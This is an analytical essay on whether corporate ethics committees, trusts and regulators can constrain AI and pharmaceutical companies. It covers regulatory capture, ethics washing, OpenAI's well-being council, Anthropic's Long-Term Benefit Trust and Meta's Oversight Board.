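# Can Ethics Committees Constrain For-Profit Developers? Independent Oversight and Regulatory Capture in Big Tech and Pharma

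## Ethics committees, regulators and the meaning of capture

Ethics committees, public regulators and outside auditors oversee companies that develop drugs, AI systems and other powerful technologies. Ethics committees judge, on moral or safety grounds, whether a company's work should go ahead. Regulators draw their powers from law, and auditors check a company's conduct or products against a standard. People have long disagreed about whether any of these bodies can stop a for-profit company from doing something profitable. They also disagree about how often regulators come to serve the industry they oversee instead of the public, a process scholars call regulatory capture.

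A recent episode at OpenAI illustrates the difficulty. In October 2025 the company announced a council of outside experts to advise it on mental health and the healthy use of its products. That same month its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" that would let adults have sexually explicit conversations with its chatbot, ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relaying reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says the council objected unanimously when OpenAI briefed it on the plan in January 2026. Members expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and minors to get past the age check. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, drawing on the same reporting, puts the number of advisers at eight and adds that the age check at one point misclassified about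 12 percent of underage users as adults. OpenAI continued the work after the objection, then shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026.

The decision can't be clearly credited to the council, because employees and investors had objections too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that employees thought the feature fit poorly with the company's mission, and that engineers could not reliably keep illegal scenarios out of the output. Some investors saw a "relatively small upside" and a large risk to the company's reputation, and The Next Web suggests their objection may have been decisive. Nobody outside the company can say how much weight the council's advice would have carried against a feature expected to be very profitable. OpenAI had also kept the decision for itself from the start, writing in its announcement of the council,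 *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

### The kinds of overseer

An overseer's power depends largely on who created it, who picks and pays its members, what information it can access, and what happens when it objects.

OpenAI's council is an advisory board, an ethics committee whose advice the company is free to ignore. The company creates such a board, chooses its members and decides whether to pay them. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, paid the members of its AI ethics board $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and the board had two official meetings a year. Members who meet so rarely see roughly what the company chooses to show them. If the company goes ahead over their objections, they can only publish those objections or resign. Some companies fill these groups with their own employees instead,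 who know the projects and the people far better but whose managers can dismiss them or dissolve the group. Critics call it ethics washing when a company uses ethics boards or principles to look responsible without changing what it does.

Other ethics committees have binding power, meaning a legal or contractual right to make a decision that the company must follow. The simplest arrangement is a committee of the company's board of directors, to which the full board delegates a decision such as whether a product is safe enough to release. Shareholders normally elect the directors, and the company pays them. Directors have broad access to information. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, a director has a right to inspect the company's books and records for purposes related to the job. The committee can block a release only while the full board leaves it that authority,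 and the board can usually take it back.

A company can also give binding power to a separate legal body. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, did this by contract with its Oversight Board, which rules on whether particular posts stay up. Meta funds the board through a trust, which it pays several years in advance so that it cannot punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding salaries. But when a company breaks a contract, a court will usually award compensation and will seldom order the company to do what it promised. Rights that attach to a share in the company, or that its charter grants, are easier to enforce than contractual rights.

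Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, took the second route. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It gave one share of a special class to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which describes the company shortly before it filed to sell shares to the public, explains that this share lets the trust elect four of the seven directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They may not directly hold company stock, as *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported when the filing came out. The trust's main power is therefore to choose a majority of the board, and those directors then vote as they see fit. According to Bilanz's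 *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the trust can also stop company decisions. It is hard for outsiders to judge how far that power extends, since Anthropic has not published the trust agreement. One of the four board seats filled by the trust was vacant in October 2026, and loops notes that the chief executive breaks ties, so a board split three against three would have gone management's way.

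In medicine, the law requires an ethics committee to approve certain research on human subjects. The US calls this committee an institutional review board, or IRB, and most other countries call it a research ethics committee. A university or hospital may create its own IRB and appoint the members, or a study's sponsor may pay a commercial IRB to do the review. US rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The members read the study plan and consent form before the research starts, and they can suspend a study that is already running. If they refuse approval, the institution's officials may not overrule them. Almost no technology company has given an ethics committee this much power, but an IRB's role is limited to protecting the people in the study. Under US rules, it should not consider the long-range effects of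 applying the study's findings, so it does not judge whether the world needs the drug.

Legislatures create regulators. In the United States, the regulator for drugs is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose head the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its money comes partly from Congress and partly from user fees, which companies pay a regulator to review their products. A company seeking approval must submit its trial data, and FDA inspectors can enter its factories. If the agency refuses approval, the company may not lawfully sell the drug. On difficult applications, the agency often consults an FDA advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that votes on questions about a drug, but the agency need not follow the vote.

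Outside auditors are the hardest to generalise about. Usually the company chooses the auditor, pays it and sets by contract which records and systems it may examine. A dissatisfied auditor can write a critical report or withhold a certificate. Whether that stops the company depends on a law that makes the certificate a condition of sale, or on customers and investors who refuse to deal with a company that lacks one.

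### What counts as capture

People use the word "capture" loosely, often for any decision that a critic of business dislikes. *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a collection of studies edited by Carpenter and Moss (2014), defines it more narrowly, as occurring when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen when a law is written or when an agency applies it.

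Ordinary lobbying falls outside this definition. Companies tell regulators what they want, and regulators often need to hear it, because the companies know things about their products that nobody else does. For this reason, Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, and reserve "capture" for influence that results in a policy against the public interest. Reiss (2014) goes further and would stop using the word for close relations between agency and industry, arguing that it condemns the relationship in advance and hides what cooperation can achieve. That objection is stronger against people who treat every meeting with a company as improper than against a definition that requires harm to the public.

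Corruption also differs from capture. An official who takes a bribe for one permit commits a crime but may leave the agency's policy unchanged, while an industry can skew policy in its favor for years without anyone breaking a law. Honest error is the hardest to distinguish from capture because the two can look identical from outside. Regulators decide under uncertainty, so a sensible decision can turn out badly. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, compares this to American football, where a team that gambles on a short play and fails may still have been right to gamble.

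### The three-part test

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges capture. The accuser must offer a "defeasible" account of the public interest, one definite enough that evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. The accuser must also show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. Finally, the accuser must present evidence that the industry acted intentionally, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

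Few accusations of capture meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a now-defunct agency that controlled which airlines could enter the market. In congressional hearings in 1975, critics accused it of running something close to a cartel for existing airlines. Even there, Carpenter and Moss find proof of the industry's role elusive. They are also unimpressed by an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission would grow more inclined with age to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that a well-placed lawyer expected capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as evidence that capture occurred.

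The account of the public interest causes its own trouble, as one of Kwak's examples shows. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on a credit card. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, which put Citibank under South Dakota's laxer law. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and the bank won. Kwak does not support the decision, but he concedes that one could defend it, bad as it looks. A bank that need not follow fifty sets of fee rules may lend more cheaply, and the regulator may just have been reading the statute in the way it thought correct.

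An invented case can illustrate the whole test. A national drug agency has always required two large trials before approving a heart drug, and it now decides that one is enough. The manufacturers had asked for the change, which saves each of them two years and the cost of a trial. The following spring, an official who signed the decision takes a job with one of them. A newspaper reports that industry has captured the agency.

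If the public interest is measured in lives saved, a policy can serve it while also making manufacturers richer. For example, earlier access to effective drugs might save 900 lives a year, while the additional bad drugs approved on the basis of a single trial lead to 300 deaths. The public would gain a net 600 lives a year. Because policy would not have moved away from the public interest, the charge of capture would fail in this case.

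If the two figures were swapped, the change would cause a net 600 deaths a year. The accusation would then pass the first two parts of the test but could still be wrong. The agency's own statisticians might have proposed the single trial three years before the manufacturers wrote in, relying on estimates that later proved too optimistic. In that case, the manufacturers wanted the change and profited from it but did not cause it. The accusation becomes serious if the files show that the agency's draft kept both trials until the manufacturers' association sent a rewritten text, along with a summary of the evidence that left out a failed study, and that the final rule copied that text. Even this would be a single decision, and the definition refers to a repeated push, so an investigator would want to see how the agency handled the next few requests. The official's new job is a good reason to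 check the files, but it can't replace the evidence in them.

Carpenter and Moss admit that such a high standard will let some real capture go undetected. They accept this because they think false accusations are currently the more common mistake, and because people who allege capture often go on to demand that the agency be abolished. A reader who worries more about missing real capture might prefer Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires a bad outcome caused by industry influence but does not make intent a separate condition.

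### Degrees and directions

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence makes regulation less useful than it could be but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were abolished or entirely replaced. If the invented agency saves 10,000 lives a year compared with an unregulated market, a bad rule that reduces that number by 600 is weak capture, and the remedy is to fix the rule. Because the test is public welfare, an agency that aims only to please industry could still count as weakly captured if its rules do enough good. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter suggest that most and perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, but no one has counted the cases to settle this.

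Industry can push a regulator toward stricter rules or weaker ones. In entry-barrier capture, established firms obtain rules that keep rivals out. The invented agency would be doing this if it demanded five trials where two would do, which only the largest manufacturers could afford. Economists of the mid-twentieth century worried mostly about this kind of capture, and the concern persists in technology law. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that statutes written for a particular new technology tend to entrench dominant companies. In what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced, as they would if the invented agency dropped the second trial. Their real examples include rulings in the 1990s and early 2000s in which federal banking agencies exempted the banks they supervised from state mortgage laws. Most public complaints of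 recent decades concern corrosive capture, as did most of the worries that Wei and colleagues heard in interviews with AI policy experts.

The right remedy depends on the direction of capture. Abolishing the rules makes sense when a regulator shields incumbents from competition, but when firms have weakened a safety rule, abolishing it would give them the rest of what they wanted.

### The channels of influence

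Money is the most obvious channel of capture, though it seldom takes the form of a bribe. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it regulates, or firms may support legislators who then pressure the agency. Kwak gives the example of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US bank regulator that seems to have courted fee-paying banks by promising lax supervision. Jobs are a less visible channel. The movement of staff between a regulator and the industry, known as the revolving door, gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with future employers. Between 2009 and the middle of 2010, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists.

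Companies can also influence regulators through the information they supply. A regulator often has to rely on a company's data about its own product, and may lack the staff to check it. US agencies must also take every submission into account, so an industry with a large enough budget can overwhelm them with technical detail that no consumer group has the means to answer.

The last channel is a shared outlook. In what Kwak calls cultural capture, regulators sincerely come to share the industry's view of the world, without being paid to. Kwak describes three routes: people trust those they regard as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and listen to those they meet socially. Psychologists and economists have found such effects in experiments. In one, experimenters labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their trivia quiz scores, and those players received better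 offers in an unrelated bargaining game. A game among volunteers is very different from a ruling on bank capital, but an incident from 2010 is more relevant. When staff from a new consumer protection agency visited a large bank, one of its executives introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for one of the visitors. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Cultural capture fits the three-part test poorly, because an official who sincerely holds a belief can always give respectable reasons for it, and the firms that benefit may never have set out to instil it. Carpenter and Moss still count a change in the climate of ideas as capture only if firms deliberately worked to bring it about, for their own benefit and at the public's expense. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully concedes the problem of proof, noting how hard it is to find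 data on, for example, whose children go to school together. He argues that the idea still matters in practice because rules against bribes and gifts do nothing about friendship or prestige, and an industry that understands this will focus on forms of influence the rules do not cover.

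## The case that a company's own ethics committee cannot stop it

Sceptics point out that a company's ethics committee depends on the company for everything. The company chooses the members, decides what they may consider, controls which documents they see, pays the costs, and can close the committee if it becomes a nuisance. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti makes this argument at length in an essay collected in *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy et al., 2021). She concludes that a committee that a company houses and funds will mainly benefit the company and cannot deal with serious misconduct.

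A company that picks its ethics committee's members can pass over people likely to object. It can also give the committee a narrow remit that excludes the hardest question. Bietti imagines a committee that may ask for a facial recognition system to be equally accurate for black and white people, but may not ask whether the police should have it. Companies also limit what outsiders hear. Apple barred its in-house philosopher, Joshua Cohen, from public appearances, according to Bietti, and Microsoft's AI ethics board did not disclose the reasons for its decisions.

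Finally, a company can shut the body down. An article from The Fletcher School at Tufts University, citing the technology outlet Platformer, says OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team and dropped a commitment to safety from its mission statement. Even a body with legal rights may not be secure. According to a paper described in Fortune (June 2026), a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the company's trust.

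None of this requires bad faith. Bietti accepts that many people join these committees hoping to do some good, but thinks their motives are the wrong thing to examine.

### When overriding a committee pays

If the sceptics are right, an objection holds only when overriding it would cost the company more than obeying it. The company overrides its committee if

P > L + R + S

where P is the profit it expects to gain by going ahead instead of obeying, and L, R and S are the legal, reputational and staffing costs it expects to suffer as a result. Each expected cost is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

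Suppose a company expects $200 million in profit from a new chatbot feature, and its advisory board objects. (All figures here are invented.) The company has no duty to follow the advice, but the written objection might surface in a lawsuit. A 5 percent chance of a $100 million judgment makes the expected legal cost, L, $5 million. A 30 percent chance that members resign in public and cost the company $80 million in sales makes the expected cost of resignations, R, $24 million. A 25 percent chance that engineers leave in protest and cost $40 million to replace makes the expected staffing cost, S, $10 million. The total is $39 million, which is less than the expected profit, so the company goes ahead.

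The board would have won if the feature had been worth less than $39 million. A sceptic can therefore accept that advisory boards sometimes get their way, but only when little money is at stake. The company can also lower the threshold by making members sign confidentiality agreements. If these cut the chance of a public resignation to 5 percent, the board can stop only features worth less than $19 million.

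If the committee has a binding veto over the release and the company defies it, there is an 80 percent chance that a court stops sales before the feature earns anything, so P falls to $40 million. The legal fight costs $10 million. The press is almost certain to notice, which raises R to $72 million, and the chance of engineers leaving doubles. Defiance would now bring in $40 million and cost $102 million, so the company obeys. At these odds, it would defy the committee only if the feature were worth more than $510 million.

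Sceptics answer that the company could also get rid of the veto lawfully. It could persuade shareholders to amend the charter, or wait for committee members' terms to expire and appoint friendlier replacements.

| Invented figures, $ million | P | L | R | S | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore an advisory board | 200 | 5 | 24 | 10 | 161 |
| Defy a binding veto | 40 | 10 | 72 | 20 | −62 |
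| Remove the veto, then release | 200 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 90 |

A binding veto can stop a company only when complying costs less than the cheapest way around it. The company has to pay to remove the veto only once, so it can weigh that cost against the value of all the products it expects the committee to block. If it expected to lose three products worth $50 million each, spending $110 million to remove the veto would leave it $40 million better off, even though no single product would justify the cost.

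The inequality leaves out persuasion. A committee may know something that management doesn't, such as how easily teenagers get past an age check, and telling management may lower P. A sceptic would reply that the committee has not then stopped the company from doing something profitable, because the company no longer expects a profit. The inequality also treats the company as a single decision-maker that weighs only money, whereas some executives would give up money to avoid harm. That is a fair objection to the argument as a general law, though an executive like that might have dropped the product without a committee.

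The risk of losing staff can also discourage a company from obeying its committee, as it did at OpenAI. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that after OpenAI's nonprofit board used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, pressure from Microsoft and from employees the company could not replace got him reinstated.

### The charge of ethics washing

If a committee cannot stop the company, critics suspect ethics washing, in which ethics serves as "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint" (*Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, 2026).

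Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, gives an early example. At a conference, a member of the ethics team at Google DeepMind repeatedly described the company as ethical. It had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis, and the team member blamed the British government for that. Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethics scheme seriously:

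- early and regular contact with everyone the technology affects
- a mechanism for independent outside oversight
- openness about how and why the company reached its decisions
- a stable set of standards, with reasons for choosing them
- no use of ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights
- a clear account of what happens when the scheme conflicts with the law

A committee could meet all six of Wagner's criteria and still have no power to stop a product, so if the dependence argument is right, the list is too lenient.

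Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, make power the central test for ethics washing, which they judge by a company's conduct because outsiders can't observe its intentions. Their main example is the advisory council that Google announced on March 26, 2019 and dissolved nine days later. Its unpaid members would have met four times a year to give advice that Google's researchers could ignore. Biddle and colleagues blame the council's weakness on that design, not on its members.

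Biddle and colleagues take their account of power from organisation theory. A unit has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, nobody else can easily do its job, and the organisation's main work would soon suffer without it. An ethics office that a company can close without disruption lacks power by this definition. Biddle and colleagues point out that several technology companies have closed theirs with no obvious disruption.

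Biddle and colleagues also describe three circumstances in which closing the office would hurt the company, which roughly match the three costs in the inequality. A law may require standards that the company needs the office to meet. Customers and campaigners may punish a company that behaves badly. Investors, or workers who are hard to replace, may threaten to leave. They think a for-profit company will rarely face such pressure for long, since campaigners run short of money and consumers cannot see what happens inside the company. Even an office with real power may be too small for the company, let products skip review when a deadline is close, or help to cover up misconduct. They suggest that investigators ask whether the office can refuse a project and whether it ever has. If a company advertises its ethics but won't answer, people have reason to be suspicious.

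Google's council is a poor test of the theory, however, because it never had the chance to give Google any advice. The claim that it would have changed nothing is a prediction based on its design. The standard may also be too strict, because a committee could improve many products slightly without anyone missing it once it was gone. Biddle and colleagues concede that a powerless office might do some good, perhaps by putting up flyers that make researchers think about a risk they had overlooked, but they would still call it merely performative.

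Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars for *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* and found considerable variation in how companies use ethics, which makes the charge harder to apply to all of them.

Some critics of ethics committees dismiss ethics altogether. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls this "ethics bashing" and considers it a mistake, because to say that a company's committee is a sham is itself to make a moral argument. Harcourt (2026), in *Expert Comment*, worries instead that criticizing AI can let people avoid their own responsibility for the values these systems embody, though neither point gives a committee more power over its company.

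### Whether committees delay the law

Many sceptics think a committee that cannot stop its company does harm, because legislators who believe the company is policing itself may leave it alone. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites Rodrigo Ochigame, a former MIT graduate student who worked in the Media Lab's AI ethics group and wrote in 2019 that talk of "ethical AI" had served a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Bietti suspects that Meta's Oversight Board has a similar effect, giving courts and legislators a reason to stay away and leaving the company free to design its News Feed algorithms as it pleases while people argue about which posts should stay up. De Brún and Satija make the same complaint about public benefit corporations, whose public purpose they call a "mirage of altruism" that helps companies escape regulation.

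These accounts are better evidence of what companies want than of what they achieve. Experiments on environmental regulation come closer to measuring what they achieve. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) told voters, activists and government officials about voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. An earlier working paper (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2017) reported the effect only when nearly all companies joined. If ethics committees work the same way, they might hold back a law when companies across an industry have them, but a single company's committee would do little.

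Later experiments cast doubt on even that. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023) ran two studies with more than 2,800 Americans for *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* Learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on support for a bottle deposit law. Learning about Walmart's efforts on insecticides that harm bees raised support for regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Participants thought Walmart was already helping to fix the problem, which lowered their support, but they also thought the company was less likely to oppose the rules, which raised their support. When Kim and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment on whole-industry programmes, they found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support fell by less than 2 points.

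A committee could therefore probably do more to delay a law through its effect on officials and legislators than through public opinion, because a company with a respected committee may get a better hearing when it lobbies. Kim and colleagues did not test this, and none of these experiments involved AI or an ethics committee.

The historical evidence that ethics initiatives prevent regulation is also mixed. Wagner complained in 2018 that the European Commission was drafting ethics guidelines for AI without saying when it would legislate, but the European Union has since passed a binding AI Act. Nobody can say whether the guidelines delayed it. Bietti acknowledges that Axon's ethics board recognised the need for public oversight of facial recognition, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such boards exist to prevent regulation.

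### Three companies under different legal structures

A duty or trust built into a company's legal structure should be harder to ignore than an advisory board. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, examines whether such structures change what AI companies do by comparing the legal forms of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their conduct. All three say they build AI to benefit humanity. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, became a hybrid that capped investors' profits, and is now a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust.

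Lévesque concludes that the companies "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and choose money when it conflicts with their mission. Lévesque's main reason is the cost of AI, which forces companies to keep raising capital. Anthropic, for instance, made an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had already described what they call "amoral drift", in which market pressure and weak legal safeguards slowly destroy a company's social mission. In *Coming Soon*, which announced the report, Lévesque (2026) predicted that selling shares to the public would weaken the mission further but also give activists new openings as shareholders and under securities law.

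Three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers and engineers. If they behave alike, legal structure may make no difference, or competition may obscure its effect. The need to raise capital can't fully explain any similarity, because Alphabet can fund much of its AI work from the profits of its other businesses.

No one can observe how Anthropic would have behaved as an ordinary corporation, or how Google would have behaved with a trust. Suppose two companies each consider twenty risky but lucrative products, and one company's trustees privately talk its managers out of two. Outsiders would see twenty launches at one company and eighteen at the other, and would reasonably call both market-driven, even though the trustees had stopped two products.

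OpenAI's history allows a comparison of one company under different legal structures, but OpenAI also grew from a research laboratory into a seller of mass-market products while its structure changed. It made that change partly to raise money, so market pressure may have shaped both its structure and its conduct. This also supports the sceptics, since it suggests that a company will change its legal form when the old one makes it too hard to raise money.

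However, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object to the rewriting, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). One requires directors to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security.

The three cases support the claim in Lévesque's announcement that structure alone does not make companies live up to their missions. The announcement also makes a stronger claim, that these structures "cannot withstand financial pressure". Establishing that would require looking at how often a committee or trust lost when it tried to block something lucrative.

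## The case that a committee with legal power can hold a company to its promises

Supporters of legally powerful committees accept most of what sceptics say about weak ones. A council that Google could ignore, and close after nine days, was never likely to stop a product. But supporters think the weakness comes from how companies set up their committees, which they could change. A company can give a committee power that is hard to take back, for instance by putting the committee's funding in a trust or by agreeing not to change the committee's rules without its consent.

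A binding veto can constrain a company even by the sceptics' own arithmetic. In the earlier invented example, the company gets past the veto because removing it costs $110 million and the blocked feature is worth $200 million. If removal had cost $250 million, the company would have obeyed.

### Why a company would tie its own hands

Self-binding means giving up some freedom in advance to get something others would otherwise refuse. For example, a company that borrows may promise its lenders not to take on more debt, and lenders who believe the promise charge less interest. An AI company might bind itself to win customers' trust or attract staff. It might also do so to get legal approval, as OpenAI did with its concessions to two attorneys general.

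Suppose the company in the example wants to hire engineers whose work would earn it $300 million. They will join only if they believe a committee can stop a dangerous release, and everyone expects the committee to block the $200 million feature. If removing the veto costs $110 million, the engineers will expect the company to remove it, so they won't join. If removal costs $250 million, they will believe the promise and join. The company then loses the feature but gains their work, and ends up $100 million better off because it is less free to remove the veto.

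The promise therefore works only if the company gets more in return than it expects to lose by keeping its word, and if breaking the promise would cost more than the company would gain. The second condition is harder to meet because the company makes the promise before anyone knows how much it could gain by breaking it. If removing the veto cost $250 million, the company would still profit by removing it to sell a product worth $1 billion.

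A promise that a company can rewrite by itself is weaker still. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* cites Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which had included a pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. The company removed most of that pledge in February 2026. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead.

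### Five design choices

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) set out the choices a company faces when creating a committee: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision rules and resources. Nobody has measured which options reduce harm, so they base their arguments on a handful of existing committees and general reasoning about incentives.

A committee might advise the directors, oversee releases of models and research, help assess risks, review how the company manages them, or interpret the company's ethics principles. Overseeing releases probably gives a committee the most direct influence over harm, because the company can still fix or withhold a model before its release. Advice helps only if the directors are able and willing to act on it. A committee could also take reports from whistleblowers, which Schuett and colleagues consider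 very promising but so delicate that it could easily make things worse.

The committee can be legally part of the company or separate from it. Employees on an internal committee know the company better but have little protection if they oppose a profitable product. Members of an external committee, such as Meta's Oversight Board, are freer to put the public first. An external committee could also serve several companies and build expertise, but it takes longer to learn what is happening inside a company. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept one because it would weaken their control.

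The first appointments to a committee matter most. Staff petitions against two of Google's appointees contributed to the collapse of its council. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special formation committee, with enough time and expertise, should often choose the first members. Those members should then pick their successors, since a company that keeps appointing members can gradually steer the committee. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and an unwelcome decision should never qualify. Full-time members could examine complex cases in more depth, but few qualified people are available full-time.

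A committee's decision rules can determine the result. On a ten-member committee, a majority of all members means six votes. If only those present count and seven attend, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold biases a committee towards inaction. Inaction suits a company that can release a model unless the committee objects, but it blocks the release if the company needs the committee's approval.

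The company must also decide whether its directors can override the committee. One option is to let them do so by a majority at least as large as the committee's. If eight of ten committee members voted to block a release, six of seven directors would have to vote to overrule them.

The last choice concerns resources. Schuett and colleagues prefer indirect funding, such as Meta's trust, to direct payment by the company. Information is harder to guarantee than funding, because a company can withhold documents, send them late or hide the important part in a long file. Schuett and colleagues advise committees to compare several sources, and expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assurance firms. Even a committee with binding power can struggle to get information. Under the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025), Meta may refuse a request for more information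 if Meta itself determines that the board does not reasonably need it.

Schuett and colleagues think most of a committee's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue its mission, not only on its design.

### Minimum conditions from two Oversight Board members

Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, propose a shorter list. They want leading AI companies to consider independent bodies that rule on specific decisions. At a minimum, they say, such a body needs:

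- irrevocable funding
- members with fixed, staggered terms, removable only for cause
- members from around the world
- published decisions with reasons
- a defined remit that can adapt to new challenges, and a duty to act
- a clear distinction between binding decisions and advice, with a public reply from the company to both

The funding and tenure rules limit the company's ability to punish members for their decisions. Staggered terms also slow any attempt to replace them. If nine members serve three-year terms and three leave each year, even a company that controlled every appointment would need two rounds, a year apart, to install a majority. It could replace all nine in a single round if they served one-year terms. Yoshino and Lemos criticise the one-year terms at Anthropic's trust, although its trustees choose their own successors.

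Requiring a company to reply to a committee's recommendations makes it defend itself in public even when it need not follow them. Meta, for example, has 60 days to answer the Oversight Board's recommendations. A duty to act would presumably stop a committee from avoiding awkward cases, but Yoshino and Lemos do not say when it would apply. The Oversight Board, on which they both sit, may choose which cases it hears.

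Yoshino and Lemos have a stake in the model because they sit on the Oversight Board, whose members reportedly earn six-figure salaries. Most of their conditions match the board's design. The board may also need new sources of money. According to Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, Meta cut the board's funding significantly in 2026 and told members that it might stop paying after 2028. One option discussed was for the board's trust to create a new body to do similar work for other technology platforms.

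This does not make the conditions wrong. Yoshino and Lemos are open about their membership and call the board "a work in progress". But a founding board member, writing in Just Security, asks for more than they do, seeing dependence on one company's money as a weakness and suggesting an industry-wide fund.

### The slowness of law and the limits of volunteering

Yoshino and Lemos support legislation but think it is too slow to be enough on its own. They expect a law written for today's technology to arrive after companies have already replaced it. Yoshino and Lemos are responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warns in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to act.

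A standing committee can work much faster than that. The Oversight Board must finish an expedited case within 30 days, and Meta then has seven days to carry out the ruling. Amodei still wants binding law, including mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and government authority to block their release.

A voluntary committee covers only the companies that agree to join. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), a podcast episode about the Oversight Board, Yoshino describes inviting other technology companies to join and being turned down repeatedly. Yoshino suggests that they saw the board as Meta's, worried about confidentiality and did not want to give a competitor the credit. They could also read the board's published opinions for free. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the board's creation, had talked to companies that considered setting up their own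 boards. They said they had not done so mainly because their reputations were not suffering as Meta's was.

The theory of self-binding predicts that a company has most reason to bind itself when it badly needs trust. Facebook, as Meta was then called, created its Oversight Board after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of user data, and after critics blamed it in part for the massacre of Rohingya in Myanmar. Facebook's *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) presented the legal trust as one response to calls to make the board independent. A company with a better reputation, or with customers who don't care, has less to gain from such a promise, though it may be just as dangerous.

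This also weakens the argument that committees are quicker than laws. Yoshino told Frazier and Klonick that AI companies will probably not create such bodies until they face a crisis comparable to Facebook's. If a company sets up a committee only after a disaster, the committee may come no sooner than a law would. Yoshino also grants that only lawmakers can stop companies from racing each other to the bottom, and he expects regulation to play a huge part in governing AI. He denies that committees hold regulation back, and says he has seen no evidence that the Oversight Board slowed the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms.

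### Who can change the charter

A company usually writes its committee's charter and can often amend it. The Oversight Board's charter (2023) guards against unilateral changes by requiring Meta, a majority of the individual trustees and a majority of the board to agree to any amendment. The board's own vote is the stronger protection, because Meta appoints the trustees under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023) and so has some influence over them.

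Yoshino and Lemos leave this rule out of their minimum conditions, though it answers the objection better than any condition they include. They come closest elsewhere in the article, where they ask for standards "beyond the company's power to change out of day-to-day convenience". International human rights law would qualify, since no company can rewrite it. But they would also accept standards that the company wrote and committed to in advance, which leaves open who can amend them.

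Secure terms help only if the company needs the members' consent to amend the charter. The company then cannot quickly replace members who refuse a change. Without that requirement, it can amend the charter to abolish the secure terms. Published reasons and compulsory replies don't prevent an amendment either, although a committee that is free to publish can warn the public about one and so make it harder to make. A duty to act doesn't restrain the company, because it binds only the committee.

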